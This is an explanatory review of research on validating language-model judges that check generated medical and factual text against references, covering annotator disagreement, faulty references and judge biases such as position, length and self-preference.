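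Researchers can save work by choosing texts that are likely to contain errors, as the Pali study did, or by planting errors. But planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The missed errors are all among the claims the judge passed, so checking only the flagged claims will not find them. In the visit notes, about one in 28 of the sentences GPT-5 passed was an error, so the clinicians had to read many correct sentences to find each miss.

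### Sentences and whole documents

Bedi and colleagues also compared labels for whole documents, counting a document as positive if it had at least one unsupported sentence. GPT-5 agreed with the first clinician on 14 of the 15 visit notes, as often as the two clinicians agreed with each other, even though it had missed half of the errors that clinician had marked.

The two results are compatible because a judge needs to find only one error to correctly label a document that contains errors. Suppose a note has three errors and the judge has an independent 50% chance of finding each. It will find at least one of them 88% of the time, but all three only 13% of the time. A judge can also get the document right for the wrong reason, by missing the real error and flagging a correct sentence. False alarms add up too, because the visit notes averaged 31 sentences. If a judge wrongly flagged just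 1.4% of correct sentences, about a third of error-free notes would have at least one false flag.

Document labels are suitable for deciding which notes a clinician should reread in full. If the clinician will reread only the flagged sentences, sentence labels matter more, because the clinician would miss any errors in the unflagged sentences.

### Level with the experts, but finding different errors

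On the hospital summaries, GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians about unsupported sentences slightly more (F1 0.48) than the clinicians agreed with each other (F1 0.44). As with significant CT errors, though, the experts' agreement with each other is a low standard. The first clinician marked 12 sentences and the second marked 6, but only 4 were marked by both.

GPT-5 marked 14 sentences as errors, including 5 of the 6 that the second clinician marked but only 6 of the 12 that the first clinician marked. The published counts imply that neither clinician marked 6 or 7 of GPT-5's 14 sentences. These may be real errors that both clinicians overlooked or mistakes by GPT-5, and the F1 score can't distinguish between the two.

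GPT-5 missed some errors that both clinicians had marked, not only debatable ones. In the visit notes, two clinicians independently marked the same 24 sentences as unsupported. GPT-5 matched only 13 of the second clinician's error labels in total, so it must have missed at least 11 of those 24 sentences. The hospital summaries are consistent with GPT-5 missing only debatable errors, since it found at least 3 of the 4 errors that both clinicians had marked there.

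The chest X-ray summaries have too few errors to support any conclusion: GPT-5 marked four sentences, and the clinicians marked three and two. Across all three datasets, GPT-5 matched 42 of the clinicians' 83 error labels. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5's labels to set a warning threshold, which caught 73 of the 83 by flagging many more sentences.

### Could the judge replace an annotator?

The replacement test that Nagl and colleagues used on law exams comes from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), who proposed it in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three human annotators and has four steps:

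1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, compare the judge's label and the left-out annotator's label with those of the remaining annotators. Whichever matches more of them gets a point, and both get one if they tie.
3. Average the points over all items. The judge wins if its average is significantly higher than the annotator's average minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$. The allowance reflects the judge's lower cost, and the recommended value is 0.2 when the annotators are experts.
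4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

This test gives a clear yes or no, and it compares the judge with real people instead of an arbitrary target such as a kappa of 0.6. But it works badly when errors are rare. Suppose three clinicians label 100 claims and all mark the same five errors. A judge that never marks an error will tie with the left-out clinician on 95 claims and lose on five. Its average is 0.95 and the clinician's is 1. The gap of 0.05 is well within the allowance, so the judge beats all three clinicians without finding any errors.

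Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. In one of their datasets, 89% of news summaries got the top score for consistency, and a model that always gave the top score would have passed their test. A small Mistral model with similarly lopsided scores did pass.

Their remedy is to weight the items so that each label counts equally overall. In the example, each error would then weigh as much as 19 correct claims, and the judge would fail because its average would drop to 0.5. However, the 100 weighted claims provide only as much information as 19 equally weighted ones, so the recommended 50 to 100 items are too few when errors are rare.

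In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) instead replace one of three human labels on each item with the judge's label and check whether the panel's agreement, corrected for chance, falls by more than a small margin. The judge that never marks an error would fail this test, since agreement in the example would drop from 1 to about 0.48.

One study tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. One image dataset came with independent correct answers. On that dataset, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

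Neither test separates missed errors from false alarms. Omar and colleagues note that the tests also can't detect mistakes the judge shares with the annotators. A judge may also pass because the annotators were poor, so both groups ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with each other. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians, one fewer than either test calls for.

### What a validation should report

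A validation should report all four counts separately for each dataset and each expert, along with the same counts for one expert against another. Readers can then calculate sensitivity, precision and kappa, and estimate the uncertainty in each. They also need to know how many documents the claims came from and whether the researchers chose the sample at random or enriched it with errors.

Researchers should split the counts by severity. In *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), another study of Pali translations, a panel of three models found two thirds of the major errors but missed many of the minor ones. Its kappa with the author's labels was 0.65 for major errors and 0.50 for errors of any kind. GPT-5's labels on the medical summaries have no severity grades, so the counts don't show whether the 16 errors it missed in the visit notes were wrong drug doses or harmless slips.

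Splitting the counts by type of error also matters, because a judge's mistakes are rarely spread evenly. Tang and Qu looked at sentence pairs that people had accepted but the main validating model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had flagged when it rated each sentence separately. Ten other language models scored 18.9 points lower on these pairs than on the accepted pairs that Gemini had passed. Deleting the flagged pairs would have made the grammar test easier for language models, and the overall agreement rate would not have shown this.

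Where privacy rules allow, researchers should also publish every label on every claim. Bedi and colleagues' counts show only that GPT-5 missed between 11 and 15 of the 24 errors that both clinicians found in the visit notes. The individual labels would show exactly which errors it missed.

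## What if the reference or the human labels are wrong?

So far, we have treated the experts' labels as correct when measuring the judge, and the reference as correct when the judge labels the generator's output. Both contain mistakes. Mistakes in the reference mostly lead the judge to label correct claims as errors. When annotators miss errors that the judge finds, the judge can look unreliable.

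### What a correct reference adds

*No Free Labels* (2025) compared judges with human experts on 1,200 model answers, many to questions about business and finance. Each judge graded with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person. The researchers also checked whether the judge could answer each question itself. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the experts for three of the five judges, on the grading task where agreement was higher.

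| Judge | Can it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | no | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

A human reference helped most on the questions that the judge couldn't answer. The judge's own answer was useful only when it was right. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also reports that answering the question first makes a judge better at spotting wrong answers if its own answer is correct, but makes it penalise correct answers if its own is wrong. Newer judges could answer more of these questions, but would still have this problem with the ones they can't answer.

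The experts graded with the human reference in front of them, and their instructions told them to treat it as correct even if they noticed a mistake in it. This is partly why a judge given the same reference agreed with them more.

GPT-4o's answers worked almost as well as human-written references once people had confirmed that they were correct, so a team could save time by checking references instead of writing them. The checking matters because a slightly wrong reference was sometimes worse than none. It led judges to reject correct answers, which an unrelated reference did not.

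### Does a judge follow a false reference?

Sometimes a judge ignores a false reference. In one case from *No Free Labels*, the reference confused annuities, which pay a regular income, with IRAs, a type of American retirement account. GPT-4o was told that the reference was always correct, but it identified the mix-up and accepted the correct answer anyway. Its verdict was factually right, but the task was to grade against the reference.

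In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how 13 judges handle false references, using four sets of questions. They replaced each correct reference with a false one, then wrote one answer that matched the correct reference and another that matched the false one. The judge was supposed to accept whichever answer matched the reference it was given. Some false references were plausible, such as one goalkeeper's name in place of another's. Others were random names or terms of the same type.

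The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the judges lost on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the reference was false.

| Judge | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Judges lost the most accuracy on answers that matched the false reference, because they often rejected those answers. The judges' own knowledge seems to have caused this. The loss nearly disappeared when the researchers chose a false reference that matched what the judge had already learned. It was also small for facts that change quickly, which models are less likely to have learned firmly.

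Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem, which holds for size, since larger models were sometimes worse than smaller ones. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, and the thinking version of Qwen3 did far better than the ordinary one. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't adequately substitute for this. It reduced the loss from plausible false references on SciQ to 17.8 points but raised the loss from random ones to 66.2. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss from random ones only to 34.1.

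These experiments used general knowledge questions. A judge has no prior information about whether a particular patient has fluid around the left lung, so it will probably follow the radiologist's report. It may be more likely to overrule a reference that contradicts general medical knowledge, such as a discharge letter with an unusual but deliberate drug dose.

A judge can also depart from the reference because the question has more than one good answer. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts, which found one mistake. The question was about the boy and girl in *The Cat in the Hat*. The reference treated the question as being about the film's cast, while the generator explained that the book's characters have no names. Gemini accepted that answer, and it isn't clear that a user would have been worse off.

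### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how often incomplete references cause wrong labels. They sampled 998 answers from EVOUNA, a public collection of answers to factual questions that labels each answer by whether it agrees with a list of reference answers. Human annotators looked up the facts for 400 of the sampled answers without seeing the references. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA marks as incorrect were factually correct, while about 4% of those it marks as correct were wrong.

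Some reference lists were out of date, and others covered only part of the answer. In an earlier pilot, one question was about where a river begins and ends, but the reference included only where it ends.

Judges with access only to the references made the same kind of mistake. A judge giving yes-or-no verdicts rejected about 20% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones. Two judges that gave scores between 0 and 1 deducted an average of 0.16 to 0.17 from correct answers.

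Feng and colleagues designed a grader called FactForm to reduce these false alarms. It accepts an answer that matches a reference, unless the answer also gets something wrong about what was asked. Otherwise, it uses a short note based on Wikipedia. A language model writes the note from the question alone, so the answer being graded can't influence the choice of evidence. If the note doesn't settle the matter, the judge uses its own knowledge. The judge records each decision on a fixed form, and a program calculates the score from the form.

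FactForm deducted an average of only 0.08 from correct answers, but it gave wrong answers an average score of 0.07, compared with 0.03 for the yes-or-no judge. That trade-off may suit a benchmark, but it's less attractive if the labels are used to decide which claims reach a patient unchecked. The simpler judge was also more accurate overall on answers that EVOUNA marks as correct, since a complete, up-to-date reference is hard to improve on.

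Errors that mostly go in one direction can also distort later decisions. In the pilot, exact word matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The researchers used such labels to choose how to adjust a model's stated confidence. Under a rule that accepted answers at 80% confidence or more, the adjustment led to 57 fewer correct answers per 100 being accepted, but only 8 fewer wrong ones. It did much less harm on a second set of questions.

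### Why averaging doesn't help

One might hope to fix such errors by running the judge several times or using several judges. Feng and colleagues show why this fails by splitting the score from run $r$ into three parts:

$$\text{score}_r = \text{truth} + b + \varepsilon_r$$

Here $b$ is the error that recurs in every run and $\varepsilon_r$ is the random variation between runs. Averaging $R$ independent runs divides the typical size of the random part by $\sqrt{R}$ but leaves $b$ unchanged.

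Suppose a correct answer is missing from the references. It should score 1, but the judge gives it 0.3 on average, with a typical variation of 0.2 between runs. Averaging 16 runs reduces the variation to 0.05, but the score is still about 0.7 too low.

A panel of judges has the same problem. Mistakes peculiar to one judge tend to cancel out, but all the judges read the same incomplete reference, so greater agreement among them doesn't prove greater accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the scoring instructions made a panel of five judges agree more with each other but not with humans.

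Giving judges new information works better than adding more votes. During FactForm's development, the researchers had 26 answers that EVOUNA marked as incorrect but their annotators considered correct. Judges gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 with only the references and 0.65 to 0.78 with retrieved facts.

### Real findings that the radiologist didn't report

In radiology, the equivalent problem is a real finding that the radiologist left out of the report, such as the healed rib fracture. Someone has to look at the image to check for it, because a patient's findings can't be looked up on Wikipedia.

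The blinded review by Sharma and colleagues gives some idea of how often chest X-ray references are faulty. The radiologists marked at least one omission in 8.0% of the original human reports and at least one faulty sentence in 11.0%. They found critical errors in 4.6% of the AI reports and 3.0% of the human ones. If the two reports on a scan rarely contain the same error, roughly two in five of the critical conflicts between them would come from errors in the human report. A judge would count all of them as the generator's errors. This matters much less for a weak generator, whose own errors far outnumber those in the references.

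Findings that the reference omits could also change how CT generators compare with the fixed normal template. Most generators did worse than the template because, as Corbière and colleagues found, they added more unsupported findings than they correctly reported from the reference, but some of those added findings may be real.

Suppose a generator correctly reports 40 significant findings that the template misses, but adds 100 that the reference doesn't mention. It then has 60 more errors than the template. If an added finding is real, it should count as one less error for the generator and one more for the template, which missed it. The two therefore tie if 30 of the 100 additions are real. If we corrected only the generator's count, a tie would require 60.

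The weaker penalty that Corbière and colleagues tried can be read the same way. Counting each contradicted or unsupported claim as a quarter of an error is like assuming that 75% of these claims are harmless, or that 37.5% are real findings that the template also missed. Even then, most combinations of generator and dataset failed to beat the template. Accounting for unreported findings could therefore put some CT generators ahead of the template, but probably not most of them. The count covers only significant findings, which radiologists have less reason to leave out than minor ones such as an old rib fracture. Radiologists would need to check the added findings against the scans to find out how many are real.

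### Human annotators miss errors too

People doubted human labels before language models were used as judges. *An Uncommon Task* (2022) describes a 2009 exercise in which law students and professional reviewers labelled legal documents. The people who later checked disputed labels reported "flagrant errors" in them.

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied this problem in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The first annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical professions, and AI researchers. They labelled each section of an answer, usually a line or a paragraph. They unanimously found an error in only six of the 1,741 sections that contained claims.

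GPT-5 then looked for errors in the same answers. The researchers collected 834 sections for adjudication, a further review to decide disputed labels. The first annotators had disagreed with each other on 402 of these, and only GPT-5 had found an error in another 389. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers reviewed the sections separately. The table compares the first annotators and GPT-5 with the resulting labels.

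| Labels taken as correct | Annotator sensitivity | Annotator precision | GPT-5 sensitivity | GPT-5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After review by medical experts | 21% | 87% | 71% | 90% |
| After review by fact-checkers | 20% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Unanimous first labels only | – | – | 83% | 2% |

A typical first annotator found only about one in five of the errors. The same GPT-5 labels had a precision of 2% when scored against the annotators' unanimous labels and 90% when scored after adjudication.

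The true gap between GPT-5 and the annotators is probably smaller than it looks. GPT-5 helped choose which sections the adjudicators saw, and a section that nobody flagged counted as correct. New runs of GPT-5 and runs with Gemini did worse against the same labels but still found far more errors than a single annotator. The adjudicators also accepted as errors some problems, such as false citations, that the first annotators didn't have to check for.

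Still, the annotators missed important errors. Before seeing any comments from annotators or GPT-5, the medical experts marked a major error in 35% of their judgments on the disputed sections.

The first annotators also missed these errors in their overall ratings. Among short answers with an error in every section, their most common rating was "fully accurate".

Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, a set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and mental health. Medical experts reviewed sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the original annotators had not, and found errors in 78% of them. Some errors were trivial or outside MedExpert's scope, such as a claim about using stirrups during amniocentesis. Others could cause harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure.

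The adjudicators weren't consistent either. Two medical experts reviewed the same section in 114 cases and agreed in 92. But both found an error in 90 of those 92, so most of this agreement could have arisen by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05). Medical experts agreed with fact-checkers 73% of the time.

People can label errors reliably when the task is clear enough. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), trained annotators reached an average F1 of 95.7% on tasks designed to have objective answers. They spent about six minutes on each case.

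### When the judge and the physician disagree

These results support the argument that a judge may be right when it disagrees with a physician. The argument is more convincing for some types of disagreement than for others.

People tend to overlook some errors when they check a long, mostly correct answer, so a section that one person has passed may well contain an error. If the judge flags that section, it is worth checking again. When a person flags an error and the judge passes it, the judge is less likely to be right. The first annotators in Cecil and Freedman's study flagged few sections, but the adjudicators upheld 75% to 87% of those flags. GPT-5 also missed errors in Bedi and colleagues' visit notes that two clinicians had found independently.

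The pattern reverses when people have to search for support. The assessors in Thakur and colleagues' search-citation study had to do this and sometimes overlooked supporting text, so a judge that is more lenient than they were may be right.

Adjudication can settle a disagreement if the adjudicator has the necessary evidence. Someone with both radiology reports can decide whether the judge misread a sentence, but they would need the image to decide whether the rib fracture exists. Even with all the evidence, there may be no settled answer to whether an error is clinically significant, and a second physician may only add another opinion.

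Checking only the disagreements also makes the judge look more accurate than it is. In the earlier example of 200 claims, the judge found 14 of the 20 errors the expert had marked (70%) and flagged 9 claims that the expert had passed. Suppose an adjudicator decides that 4 of those 9 flags were right, and that 2 of the 6 marked claims the judge missed weren't errors. There are now 22 errors, of which the judge found 18, so its sensitivity rises to 82%.

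Nobody has rechecked the 171 claims that both the judge and the expert passed. If five of these contain errors, the judge found only 18 of 27 errors, or 67%. Rechecking only the disagreements can't lower the judge's agreement with the final labels, because errors that both missed stay hidden.

Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling the agreed cases too. Their annotators labelled all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with any of the three reference-based judges, and a random 233 of the other 831. Each of the 233 counted as several answers in the results, to represent the ones nobody checked.

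Other designs leave larger gaps. In *Counsel* (2026), a study of judges that check the work of AI agents, annotators reviewed only the cases in which a judge had flagged an error. This saves effort, but it can't reveal errors in the cases that the judges passed. For *JuICE* (2026), a test of cultural errors in model-written text, two native speakers and two language models each proposed errors. An error proposed by one person needed the other's approval, and an error proposed by a model needed approval from both people. This keeps doubtful errors out of the test set, but it may also exclude real ones that one of the two people didn't recognise.

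Whether people see a model's label before making their own judgment also matters. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that asking people to correct a model's output invites "rubber-stamping". That may partly explain why the assessors in the search-citation study agreed with GPT-4o more often when they saw its label first. Cecil and Freedman had their medical experts judge each section before reading the comments from annotators and GPT-5, and then revise their judgment if they wished. Some experts who had initially seen no error changed their minds. The comments may have pointed out something they had overlooked, or persuaded them of something false. Because the experts judged each section first and the study kept both judgments, other researchers can examine those changes.

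## Which biases do judges have, and which remain when a reference is given?

A judge is biased if something irrelevant, such as the length of a text or the name of its author, shifts its verdicts in a consistent direction. Most researchers who study these biases ask judges to pick the better of two answers, with no reference. A reference check has no second answer, so some of these biases can't arise in the same form. Others can, and a few mainly affect reference checks.

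### Position

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears, such as first of two. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured it in 21 judges from nine providers, as part of a study with about 541,000 judgments. The judges compared pairs of answers from three public test sets. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as better. The researchers checked the verdicts against these labels, showed each pair in both orders, and repeated the comparisons three to five times.

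The table shows six of the 21 judges. An unbiased judge that sees every pair in both orders will choose the first answer half the time. Position bias is how far a judge's rate is from one half, so a bias of 0.192 means that the judge chose one position about 69% of the time. Length bias is the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers.

| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias | Length bias |
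|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.083 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.192 | 0.001 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest position bias, at 0.002. Newer models were not always better. For example, GPT-5.4 was more biased than GPT-4o (0.045). The researchers turned off built-in reasoning to keep the judges comparable, so these models might do better in normal use.

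The two judges with the strongest position bias, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also very consistent, with reliability of 0.992 and 0.988 across repeated runs. Repeating a question therefore doesn't test for bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent.

For all 21 judges, raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to agreement by chance, but chance can't explain all of it. If a judge agreed with people 85% of the time and chance alone would produce 33%, kappa would still be almost 0.8. Much of the gap probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie, which the raw figure excludes and kappa apparently includes. A judge's rank could also change with the test set. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench.

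These position results apply to reference checking only by analogy, because the judge is checking a draft against a reference, not choosing between two answers. It might still check the last findings in a long CT report less thoroughly than the first, but a test with pairs of answers can't show this.

### Length and formatting

All 21 judges showed almost no length bias (below 0.011), but *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same models differently and found much larger effects. Soumik paired answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added detail but no new facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one.

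| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Soumik's test isolates length better, since the two answers contain the same facts. The near-zero correlations are also surprising because Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that simple programs that read only surface features, such as length and formatting, could reproduce 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench. If length accounts for part of that, judges that mostly agree with those votes should show some correlation with length too.

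Formatting had an even larger effect in Soumik's study. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, with scores of 0.40 to 0.76. In a sample of 30 pairs, these judges chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

Splitting a draft into claims removes most of its formatting and filler before the judge checks the claims against the reference. Length still affects the final score because a longer draft has more claims that could be wrong.

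### Preference for a model's own text

Some judges are more lenient towards text that they or a related model wrote. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether this happens even when the criteria are objective. They measured how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the text had failed it. They then divided the judge's rate for its own texts by its rate for texts from unrelated models. If a judge made this error on 6% of the failed criteria in its own texts and 4% of those in unrelated models' texts, the ratio would be 1.5.

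The 12 judges had ratios between 0.98 and 1.47 on simple instructions such as "no commas", and only two were clearly above 1. The effect was much stronger when the judges had to decide whether a program would pass a test. GPT-5's ratio was 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly overall, so its ratio may compare two fairly low error rates. A plausible explanation for the stronger effect is that a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program will misunderstand it again when judging the program. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the result, since GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands.

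On HealthBench, GPT-5 favored its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, after adjustment for its general leniency. The small Gemma 3 4B favored its own by 10.9 points, while the Llama models showed no clear self-preference. Pombal and colleagues had no human verdicts for this comparison, so they used the majority vote of five judges, one from each model family, which probably makes the bias look smaller than it is.

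*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar pattern in rankings of medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and answers from the judge's model family got about the same advantage. Hiding the names of the answers' authors gives little protection against this bias, which fell by about 8% when the researchers revealed the names.

The judge had no reference report in any of these tests, but the programming test shows that a clear standard isn't enough to prevent the bias. A reference probably limits the bias more when the two reports plainly contradict each other, such as when one describes an enlarged heart and the other a normal one. The bias can have more effect when the judge has to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing or whether a difference is significant. Using a judge from a different model family than the generator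 is a sensible precaution.

### Confident wording

Judges sometimes prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident or cites an authority. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote pairs of answers, one known to be better, so that the worse answer had one of these features. It then measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong. For four general-purpose models from 2025, the share was 3% to 11% when the worse answer cited an authority and 6% to 12% when it sounded confident. For Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically as a judge, the shares were 63% and 68% respectively.

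Random variation explains some of the smaller figures. Across all 12 biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 of 4,504 verdicts from right to wrong, but it also changed 291 from wrong to right.

In a reference check, the more common problem is a draft that is more certain than its reference. If the radiologist wrote "possible rib fracture" and the generator wrote "rib fracture", the judge has to notice one missing word. Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice such changes, using scientific claims and the evidence for them. They made small edits so that a claim went further than its evidence, and three human annotators checked the direction of each edit. Seven judges graded the claims, each with a cut-off set so that at least 90% of harmless edits left its verdict unchanged.

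| Edit to the claim | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 45% |
| Extending the claim to another field | 45% |
| Removing a condition | 38% |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | 24% |
| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | 21% |
| Harmless edits, such as a change of word order | about 5% |

All seven judges were small or inexpensive models. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to 56% of the edits that mattered and Llama 4 Scout to 9%. Stronger judges may do better, but the weakness matters for radiology, where wrong degrees of certainty were among the most common errors in Corbière and colleagues' CT test set. RadMatch's rules for hedging may help the judge notice changes in certainty.

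### Scale direction

A judge that scores text from 1 to 5 may be influenced by the numbers themselves. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converting the scores back. They also ran the normal scale twice, because judges don't always repeat their own scores. They counted as bias only the extra disagreement that appeared when the scale was reversed.

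On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated its score 97.7% of the time, but its reversed score matched just 80.8%, a difference of about 17 points. The difference was 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for GPT-4o mini. Across seven judges and five test sets, 30 of the 35 differences were larger than 2 points.

A source text seems to reduce the bias. Six of the seven judges were least affected when they rated whether a summary was consistent with its source, and three of them showed differences below 2 points. The seventh, GPT-5.4, showed its largest difference (8.7 points) on this criterion. Kim and colleagues suggest that an outside text gives the judge a firmer basis for its score, but they haven't tested that explanation separately.

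Labels such as "supported" and "contradicted" have no numerical scale to reverse. RadMatch and CRIMSON also avoid most of the problem, because a program calculates the score from the judge's decisions.

### Strictness and leniency

Even with a reference, a judge can be too strict and label too many claims as errors, or too lenient and label too few. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with a task very close to reference checking. Nine models read one sentence and decided whether another followed from it, contradicted it, or did neither. These labels correspond roughly to supported, contradicted and unsupported. For each pair, Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct.

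All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs. About half of their mistakes on these pairs were false "contradiction" labels, although only 16.5% of all the pairs were true contradictions. These judges were therefore too strict, labelling pairs as contradictions when most people saw no conflict. The sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so such mistakes are probably rarer in ordinary text.

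In Thakur and colleagues' study of search citations, GPT-4o was instead more lenient than the human assessors. Strictness depends on the model, the prompt and the available labels, so it has to be measured for each set-up. An incomplete reference increases strictness by making correct claims look unsupported.

A judge that is too strict to the same degree with every generator can still rank them correctly, but it will overestimate how many claims are wrong.

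### Why a panel helps less than its size suggests

Several judges can outvote one judge's mistake, but only if the others don't make the same mistake. Suppose there are $k$ equally accurate judges, and the errors of any two have an average correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the panel's average error is then $(1+(k-1)\rho)/k$ times that of one judge. For $n$ independent judges it would be $1/n$. Setting these equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

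$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The panel was therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to no more than 2.6.

The judges also tended to make the same errors. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas judges with independent errors would have been wrong on about 0.02%. They shared these errors even though they could always see the first sentence of each pair and check the second against it.

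Using judges from different companies helped little, because correlations were only slightly higher within model families than between them. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

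Family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, where errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. The 21 judge set-ups were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat each individual judge. Grolleau and colleagues' jury of ten also did much better than its members at finding key facts in hospital summaries. Kohli's panel, however, beat its best member on only one dataset, by 0.2 points. A panel can still be the safer choice, because a team without human labels wouldn't know which member was best.

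Asking the same judge several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested juries made up of repeated answers from one model. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, the errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. These small gains are weak evidence that extra votes are wasted, because a judge that is wrong more than half the time should get worse with independent voting. More convincing evidence comes from the wider result on LLMBar, where a formula that assumed independent errors missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 points, and one that included the correlation between errors missed it by 0.8 points. Juries of different models also did worse than they would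 have if their errors were independent.

### When the score changes but the generator doesn't

The wording of the judges' prompt can change a generator's measured error rate even if its drafts stay the same. In Kohli's tests, however, rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels changed the panel's accuracy by less than one point. The accuracy of individual judges may have changed more.

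Another cause is variation between runs. Kim and colleagues set the judges' sampling temperature to 0, which should minimise randomness, but the judges repeated their scores between 64% and 98% of the time, depending on the model and test set. The lowest figures came from a ten-point scale, which leaves more room for small differences.

Changing the judge can have a larger effect. Yang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and replaced the judge Qwen3 1.7B with the larger Qwen3 32B. Accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on LLMBar but stayed at about 77% to 78% on PandaLM, another set of paired answers. On 200 technical support answers with three possible labels, accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, though the drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of successive MiniMax versions differed by at most 2.2 points on the paired tests. Judges with similar or equal accuracy can still assign different labels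 because they can make different mistakes.

Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Norman and colleagues warn about this but didn't measure it, since they ran all their tests within five weeks. In the earlier example of 200 claims, the judge labelled 11.5% as errors. If an update lowered the judge's false alarm rate from 5% to 2%, that figure would drop to 8.8%, and a hospital could wrongly conclude that the generator was making almost a quarter fewer errors.

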